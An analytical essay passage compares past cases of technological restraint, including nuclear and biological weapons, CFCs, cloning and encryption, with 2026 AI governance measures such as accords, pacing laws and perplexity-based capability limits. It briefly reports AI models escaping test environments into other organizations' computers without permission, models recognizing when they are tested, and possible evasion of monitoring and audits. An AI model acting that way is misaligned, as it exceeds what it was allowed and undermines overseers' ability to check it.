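Some states that gave up nuclear weapons or did not build them were later attacked by states that had them. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research center, argues that Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a working arsenal but would have become an international pariah. In June 2025 Israel and the United States, both nuclear powers, bombed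 nuclear sites in Iran. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons, says that war demonstrated how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are. Dafoe's theory of competition between societies predicts this kind of harm to those that hold back. Germany and Japan have avoided attack and grown rich without nuclear weapons, but under American protection.

SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear powers had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. All nine countries are strengthening their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February. At their review conference in May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's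 *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). DW reports that Sweden and Finland, which long supported nuclear disarmament, have drastically changed their policies since joining NATO.

Even so, Heidegger's prediction looks too strong. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb to new countries far more than experts expected in 1963. They did much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had it, and the United States and the Soviet Union together still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

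### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the American program had only just succeeded after 25 years of effort. Britain proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971 and then helped write it, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons.

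The Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large new biological weapons program based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, examines why it did so while the United States was doing the opposite. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on these weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the full scale of the program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

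The institutional view can explain this easily. The convention had no inspectors, so *p*, the chance of catching a cheat in the two-lab game, was very low. The expected penalty *pF* was therefore small, however angry other countries might have been.

The Soviet program, like the race for the atomic bomb, also involved a belief that a rival was pursuing the same kind of weapon. In the late 1960s American officials secretly fed the Soviet Union false hints that the United States had a hidden biological program, which may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake" in a book described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

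American behavior is harder to reconcile with the competition view. The United States gave up a weapon that worked, its main rival went on building it, and the Americans did not start again after they found out. But for most of that time they did not know the full truth about the Soviet program, and by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed. They also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that the United States would use them to answer a germ attack. Poor countries without nuclear weapons give up more when they sign the convention, and almost all of them have signed.

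The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 members by the end of 2025 but no way to verify compliance. Diplomats were negotiating over this in August 2026 and had five days of talks left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The US government believes North Korea has an offensive program, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports, and has also raised concerns about Russia, China and Iran. Because nobody can inspect these countries for biological weapons, it is hard to know how much restraint there is.

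### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once in most refrigerators and spray cans. They are cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, but in the upper atmosphere they destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to end almost all production. The rules barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid to convert factories in poorer ones.

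Manufacturers had substitutes for some uses when governments signed, but not for many others, so the competition view explains this case less easily than it seems to. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Restraint can therefore lead to substitutes as well as depend on them, which Barnett and colleagues overlook when they say that restraint is easy where substitutes exist.

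Detection also worked unusually well, since CFCs mix into the air and anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

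Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Ellul would point out that the chemicals that replaced the ozone-depleting ones caused new problems. Many are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. Some of the newest coolants break down into a long-lasting acid that many scientists count among the PFAS.

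### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996 after 277 attempts. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it. Governments at the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty and adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead.

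Human cloning offers only a small advantage, and cheating would be easy to hide. A private clinic could in principle try it in secret, and no international inspectors would check. The competition view therefore explains the restraint better than the institutional view. Few people want a clone, couples who cannot conceive have other treatments, and cloned soldiers would take at least 18 years to grow up.

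Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that the resulting person passes the change on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists have not rushed to copy him. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by having doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. But interest remains, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

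Heidegger would have cared more about the remaking of human beings than about any other case. His warning of an attack on human nature worse than a hydrogen bomb was a response to a chemist's forecast that scientists would soon be able to remake living matter at will. Yet governments have mostly kept scientists from remaking people, and they have not relied only on calculations of risk. In 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, declared that cloning human beings was contrary to human dignity. Many people feel that parents should not order a child like a product. A Heideggerian could answer that couples who select embryos already do something similar.

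### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The US government never meant to give up encryption, but it wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreigners and criminals so that its agencies could go on reading their messages. Officials classified encryption software as a munition, and in 1993 they proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls but let the government unscramble them with a court order.

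In practice, American companies could freely export only encryption software with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher searched through them in eight days with borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long. The companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere. Supporters of a free encryption program called PGP printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages in Europe.

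The government gave up the Clipper chip after a few years and dropped most of the export limits in 2000. By 2026, ordinary phones encrypted messages by default. Barnett and colleagues say that officials prosecuted developers, but the government investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and never charged him.

They are right, however, that government controls on encryption failed. They compare this with Britain's attempt in the early nineteenth century to stop exports of industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated. In both cases a single government tried to keep something useful from people who wanted it and could copy it. Encryption is therefore a better guide to what happens when a government tries to recall a published AI model than to what would happen if the main developers all agreed not to build one.

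### The five cases compared

| Technology | Advantage of having it | Substitutes | Can others detect cheating? | How long restraint lasted | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | Protection by a nuclear ally | Partly | Since the 1960s or 1970s for most states that considered them | Nine countries have them, and the treaties are under strain |
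| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them | Hardly | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union carried on in secret | Almost every state has joined the ban, but nobody can verify it |
| CFCs | Cheap and safe cooling | Yes, partly because of the ban | Yes | Since the late 1980s | Legal production has almost ended |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Small and slow | Fertility treatment and embryo testing | Hardly, before a birth | Since 1996 for cloning; until 2018 for editing | No confirmed clone, and at least three edited children |
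| Strong encryption | Large for businesses and private users | None | Hardly | Until about 2000, and only partly | Almost everyone uses it |

### Prudence or poor prospects?

Most of these cases have an explanation less flattering than prudence. Nixon may have given up germ weapons because his generals had little use for them. A case study described by the Virtual Biosecurity Center attributes his decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. Such a mix is probably typical, so nobody can say how much prudence contributed.

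Some entries on Maas's list look weaker on inspection. In the early 1960s the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the idea, and satellites soon did the job better. Maas suggests that American drivers came to prefer gasoline cars to electric ones partly because they seemed more masculine, but the early batteries' short range must have mattered too. The list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the shogun's government mostly restricted guns rather than banning them, and it had no foreign wars to fight for most of that time.

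The United States tested engines for a nuclear-powered cruise missile but canceled the project in 1964. By then, ordinary missiles could already reach the Soviet Union, and the nuclear-powered one would have leaked radiation along its route. In October 2025, Russia announced that it had flown such a missile for 14,000 kilometers. Both determinists and supporters of restraint can cite this case, since the weapon was eventually developed, but only 61 years after the United States canceled its project.

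People can also pass up a technology because its builders would gain little from it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, including one on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. This might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has largely prevented even the research. The case suggests that social norms can be very powerful, but the benefits would be spread across the world, so no company or country would have captured more than a fraction of them. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

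Mixed motives for giving up a technology matter less for governance than for history. A treaty that works partly because a weapon is unreliable and expensive still works, and officials can try to make other dangerous technologies unreliable and expensive too, roughly as export controls did with nuclear weapons. The motives matter much more for predictions about AI, because societies have fewer reasons to give up a technology that works and is profitable.

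### Which cases test the Mechanize claim

Cloning offers no quick, overwhelming advantage, and substitutes for CFCs soon cooled about as well, so neither case can refute or strongly support the claim by Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize. Biological weapons are a doubtful test because nobody knows how useful they would be in a war. Encryption supports the claim, but only one government was holding the technology back.

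Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether societies give up powerful technologies, and Barnett and colleagues use them as an example. They call these weapons orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives, and say this helps explain why "many countries" built them. But only nine countries have them, while about two dozen others keep some capacity to build them. Their best reply is that most of those others had a substitute, since an ally's nuclear weapons can deter an attack as well as a country's own. This argument works for Germany and Japan but less well for Argentina, Brazil or Sweden, which had no formal nuclear protection. Sweden ended its program decades before it joined NATO.

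Those three countries had a fairly safe neighborhood or a rival willing to make a deal. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all feared for their survival, went ahead with the bomb. The advantage of a bomb seems to depend on how threatened a government feels, and other governments can change that. This is more consistent with Dafoe's view that competition varies in strength than with the view that the future is already determined.

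Barnett and colleagues' claim about humanity as a whole is better supported. No treaty prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, and South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself. None of the five cases is a clear example of the whole world forgoing a technology that worked, had no substitute and gave its owner a quick and decisive advantage. But there have been very few such technologies, so this is weak evidence for a general law.

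A determinist can also protect the claim by deciding which societies count. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects to people who dismiss counterexamples by saying the societies were not "real" technological civilizations. If a civilization is defined as a society with cities, tax officials and stone monuments, then all civilizations will have them. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish runs some risk of this, since it uses two empires that already looked alike.

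### What AI lacks

Maas thinks past restraint should make people somewhat less pessimistic about AI, but not optimistic. Developers found it easier to abandon a technology that required many years of work, with an uncertain result and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model and use the income to help pay for the next. Technologies were also easier to abandon when a single institution controlled the whole project and could cancel it, or when the public disliked the idea. In 2022 Maas judged these conditions to be absent or weaker for AI, and found that AI also lacked many of the features that had made it possible to ban weapons by treaty.

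Many researchers have looked to nuclear weapons for lessons on governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Robichaud is more sympathetic and thinks computing power could be AI's counterpart to enriched uranium, since inspectors can find large data centers. But inspectors know what a dangerous uranium plant looks like, and when he wrote in 2023 there was no agreement on the equivalent for AI. AI Impacts notes that a data center training a powerful model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

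AI might also leave less room for failure. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far survived. AI Impacts points out that if one AI system could endanger everyone, regulation that worked only as well as nuclear regulation would not be enough. The nuclear rules also took about three decades to become strict, and governments tightened them mainly after shocks, such as India's nuclear test or the discovery of Iraq's secret program.

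## Whether AI governance acts on causes or only on effects

In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organizations' computers without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it. President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

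Accords, bills and proposals have followed quickly. If competition is the underlying driver of AI risk, these measures act on the cause only if they reduce the rewards of racing, or the disadvantages of holding back, for the laboratories that could build the most capable models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it acts on | Does it make racing less rewarding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability in court (in force) | Companies whose carelessness harms someone | Harms after the event | A little |
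| EU AI Act (in force) | Companies that offer AI in the European Union | Use, and some development | Hardly |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six American companies | Development | No |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Six countries and ten companies | Use and development | No |
| Export controls on AI chips (in force) | Sellers of chips | The pace of development in China | Not for American laboratories |
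| Amodei's outline for a law (proposed) | Developers of the most capable models in the United States | The pace of development | Yes, within one country |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developers in the United States | The driver, within one country | Yes, within one country |
| OpenAI's capability limits (proposed) | Laboratories that agree to them | The driver | Yes, if all the leaders kept to them |

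### Courts and the European Union

People harmed by a careless AI company can sue it. In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei argued that obeying a future AI law should not protect a company from such suits, but that liability alone would not make AI safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and says that the incentives are misaligned.

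Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If the disaster killed everyone, no one could hold the company liable.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as software that sorts job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of those conditions by up to 16 months. The Act also covers development. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide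 annual sales, and it can order a model off the European market.

These rules do not prohibit racing. A company can train its models as fast as it likes if it assesses them properly. If it has $50 billion in sales and skips the assessments, it risks a fine of $1.5 billion. The Act still helps somewhat, because a laboratory loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too.

Laws that rely on computing power also go out of date quickly. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most advanced, had taken fewer (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses a threshold of 10²⁵, with a yearly review and an eventual switch to measuring what models can do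 (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

### Promises in Washington and Paris

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The president called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

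The accord now gives the companies until December 31, 2026 to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and until January 31, 2027 to have minimum standards for their internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no common way of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

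In the two-lab game, auditors raise *p*, the chance of catching a violation, but the accord leaves the penalty, *F*, at zero, so the expected penalty is also zero. Racing would not be a violation anyway. The auditors could matter later, because any real limit on AI development would need people inside the companies who know how to check it, and the six signers have promised to hire some.

More countries back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on November 9, but it is even weaker. Its signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

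### Speed limits in law

Amodei's second essay also outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a dangerous model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes this wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.

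Of the measures in this outline, the waiting period comes closest to acting on the underlying driver. People race largely because they expect the leader's advantage to compound, and a wait, unlike an audit, slows that compounding. Even if an AI could design and train its successor overnight, a company that had to wait 90 days between generations would produce only about four a year. But a company might get around the rule by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it, and a shorter wait does less. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year.

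Some people would slow only the release of new models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends treating models like new drugs, which companies can develop freely but have to test before selling. That would protect customers, but it would leave the race between laboratories much as it is, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and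 create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

A ban would remove the commercial reason for building superintelligence in the United States. But laboratories in other countries could carry on, just as the developer built outside the city limits after the vote in Tucson. A national ban would therefore eventually need something like the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

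### Slowing one competitor

Since 2022 the United States has slowed China's AI development with binding restrictions on sales of the most advanced AI chips. Amodei supports three further bills to tighten the controls because he wants a slowdown and thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In his view, a longer lead would give them more time for safety.

Getting ahead first works only if somebody eventually uses the lead to slow down. Zilan Qian of GovAI, the research center that Dafoe founded, heard several people in Washington say that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the anxiety has little to do with measured capabilities, since Chinese models have consistently tested months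 behind. People worry that the tests miss something, or that China's strengths in other areas will matter more. If so, no lead will ever feel safe, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

The United States may also have more room to slow down than it thinks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would give them less to learn from, so it would probably slow China too. By this estimate, limits on American computing power would use up part of the lead but not all of it. Scher and colleagues were more pessimistic, but they were considering a complete stop.

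Export controls may allow more time to reach an agreement, but they may also make one harder to reach. When Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The suspicion is easy to understand, because he asked for tighter limits on China's chips in the same essay.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, aims at the race itself. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say shared standards are needed so that more careful companies do not lose out to less careful ones. This is the problem in the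 two-lab game, and they describe it from experience. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards.

A limit has to be stated in some unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models first learn by predicting text, one word or piece of a word at a time, in a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly they predict, so lower is better. If a model gives probability *q* to the piece that comes next, it scores −ln *q* for that piece, and the average over a long text is its log-perplexity, also called its loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

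OpenAI measures its models' prediction error on its own computer code, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability the models gave the right answer rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come with these seemingly small steps. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70.

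Developers would agree on a number on this scale and promise not to go below it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to current tools for reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. After pretraining, companies improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared four of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI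 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Companies could also make a model's perplexity understate its capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text. An auditor would spot that trick, but a company could find subtler ones that auditors could catch only by examining its training methods and data.

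Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) says Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Anthropic's models with more pretraining have also scored slightly better on its automated tests for misaligned behavior, though Kaplan warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

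A limit on one way of improving AI would make the others more attractive, which is the same regrettable substitution seen with California's flame retardants. The remedy is similarly to regulate the whole class. Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and would count doubtful cases toward the limit.

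Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had admitted that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think even a limit on loss alone would be worth having, because companies could start with it and fix it later.

### What would make it binding

The larger gap is in enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that laboratories might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, with the backing of an international authority that could inspect them.

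Promises alone have a poor record. Anthropic once committed not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company dropped that commitment in 2026, citing competition. This is a very direct demonstration of the competitive view, since Anthropic had made safety its selling point and still did not want to be bound when its rivals were free.

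Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement is a legal risk. This suggests that a binding limit needs a statement outsiders can check and a penalty for lying.

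The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of the checking, although Mowshowitz says the companies are not giving them the full access they promised. Arranging a penalty is harder. Companies could sign a contract with heavy damages, but competition law may bar rivals from agreeing to limit what they make, and a company that expected to win the race might break the contract and pay. A law such as Amodei's would be stronger because a regulator could refuse permission to train, and the law would also cover companies that had not agreed to any limits.

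A limit also gets harder to enforce the longer it holds. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods that nobody was allowed to use fully. A company that broke the limit could then use all of them at once and jump ahead. In the two-lab game, the reward for racing alone would grow every month, so a penalty that deterred cheating at the start might be too small two years later. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on new training methods as well, which is as intrusive in a national law as in a treaty.

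None of this is needed if the laboratories are playing the other version of the game, in which a lead soon disappears and each prefers to hold back if the others do. Sharing information might then be almost enough for them to hold back. OpenAI published its loss figures even though they help competitors, and Anthropic did the same within two weeks. That is some evidence of trust, but neither company has yet given up a lead it expected to keep.

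### Whether politics is catching up

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the November 2026 elections. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety did well. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

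Such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Taken literally, his condition about China would allow the United States, if it is half a year ahead, to slow down for several months without falling behind at all. But the president would decide what counts as too far behind, and Qian's evidence suggests that Washington tends to see China as closer than it is.

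The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, a bill that takes 18 months to pass will apply to an industry buying four times as much computing power as when its sponsors wrote it. Growth was even faster in 2023. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

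A hopeful reading is that AI governance is young and catching up. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, neither the European Union nor the United States had a law on the most capable general-purpose models. Four years later, the European Union can fine the developers of these models, California and New York have passed laws that require safety disclosures, and two of the leading companies are asking for limits on themselves. Nuclear rules also became strict slowly.

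A gloomier reading is that governments allow AI governance only where it does not slow the leading developers. The 2025 federal AI Action Plan aimed to keep government from slowing AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. American rules and accords since then call for reports, tests and audits. Export controls slow development only for the leaders' main rival. All measures that would force a leading American laboratory to wait are still proposals. Even Anthropic, which wants such a law, earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that one critic, Nathan Calvin, thought too weak. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Calvin's view that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and apparently made it very hard for the government to block a model.

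Chinese regulators' treatment of Baidu is a partial exception, though they delayed the release of a chatbot, not the training of a more capable model.

The hopeful and gloomier readings both fit a period in which governments have mostly asked for information, since a regulator that planned to impose limits later would also begin by gathering information. The new Congress's actions could show which reading is right. The gloomier one would be wrong if Congress passed a waiting period and a regulator enforced it against a leading laboratory that wanted to go faster. If Congress instead passed another disclosure law and gave China as the reason for going no further, the hopeful reading would be hard to defend. As of December 2026, the gloomier reading fits the American record better, because the companies chose every delay themselves.

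## Whether AI weakens the institutions meant to govern it

If Congress passes a waiting period for AI laboratories, officials will have to enforce it for years against companies that keep growing richer and more useful to the government. They are more likely to do so if they answer to voters. But governments have answered to ordinary people partly because they needed them, and AI may change that. Railways and nuclear arsenals needed people to operate them, while AI could in principle run the trains, the tax office and the army. If governments stopped needing people, governance might become unable to control technology's harms and uses as well as the underlying drivers of technological risk.

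### Losing influence without a coup

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a machine that seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which no AI has to seek power and nobody has to break a law. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and all three depend on human work and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

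A state, for example, needs its people's money. More than four fifths of the US federal government's revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the government loses money if its people become too poor or sick to work. It also needs people to carry out its orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. Local officials and troops could have stopped them by force but held back, whereas machines in their place might have used it.

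Competition then gives everyone a reason to replace people. A company that keeps human staff for work AI does more cheaply will lose customers, and an army that waits for human analysts will react more slowly than its enemy. This is Dafoe's argument about selection, applied to workers instead of weapons. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and more people use it for company, so ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them.

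People normally use one of these systems to repair another, for example by passing laws to restrain companies or boycotting companies that corrupt politicians. Kulveit and colleagues think this would stop working if all three drifted at once, because each remedy would depend on a system that also needed repair. Suppose voters wanted to tax AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs. Their representatives would depend on those companies for economic growth, the voters would get much of their information from the companies' models, and unemployed people would have little money to fund a campaign.

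This process could end in an existential catastrophe, in which people cannot command enough resources even to stay alive. But depending on AI is not enough to cause this. City dwellers, for example, depend completely on farmers without being ruled by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

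*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence on how individuals hand over their judgment to AI. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users were losing touch with reality or acting against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while expressing values their human members do not hold, work could drift away from human values even while people remain employed. Handing over personal judgment is a plausible first step toward weaker institutions, but asking a chatbot how to word a text message does not itself reduce a person's power over the state.

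### What oil states suggest

Some governments already live mostly on money that their people did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Such a government can keep taxes low and pay for jobs, subsidies and police, so its people have less reason to demand a say and less power to insist on one.

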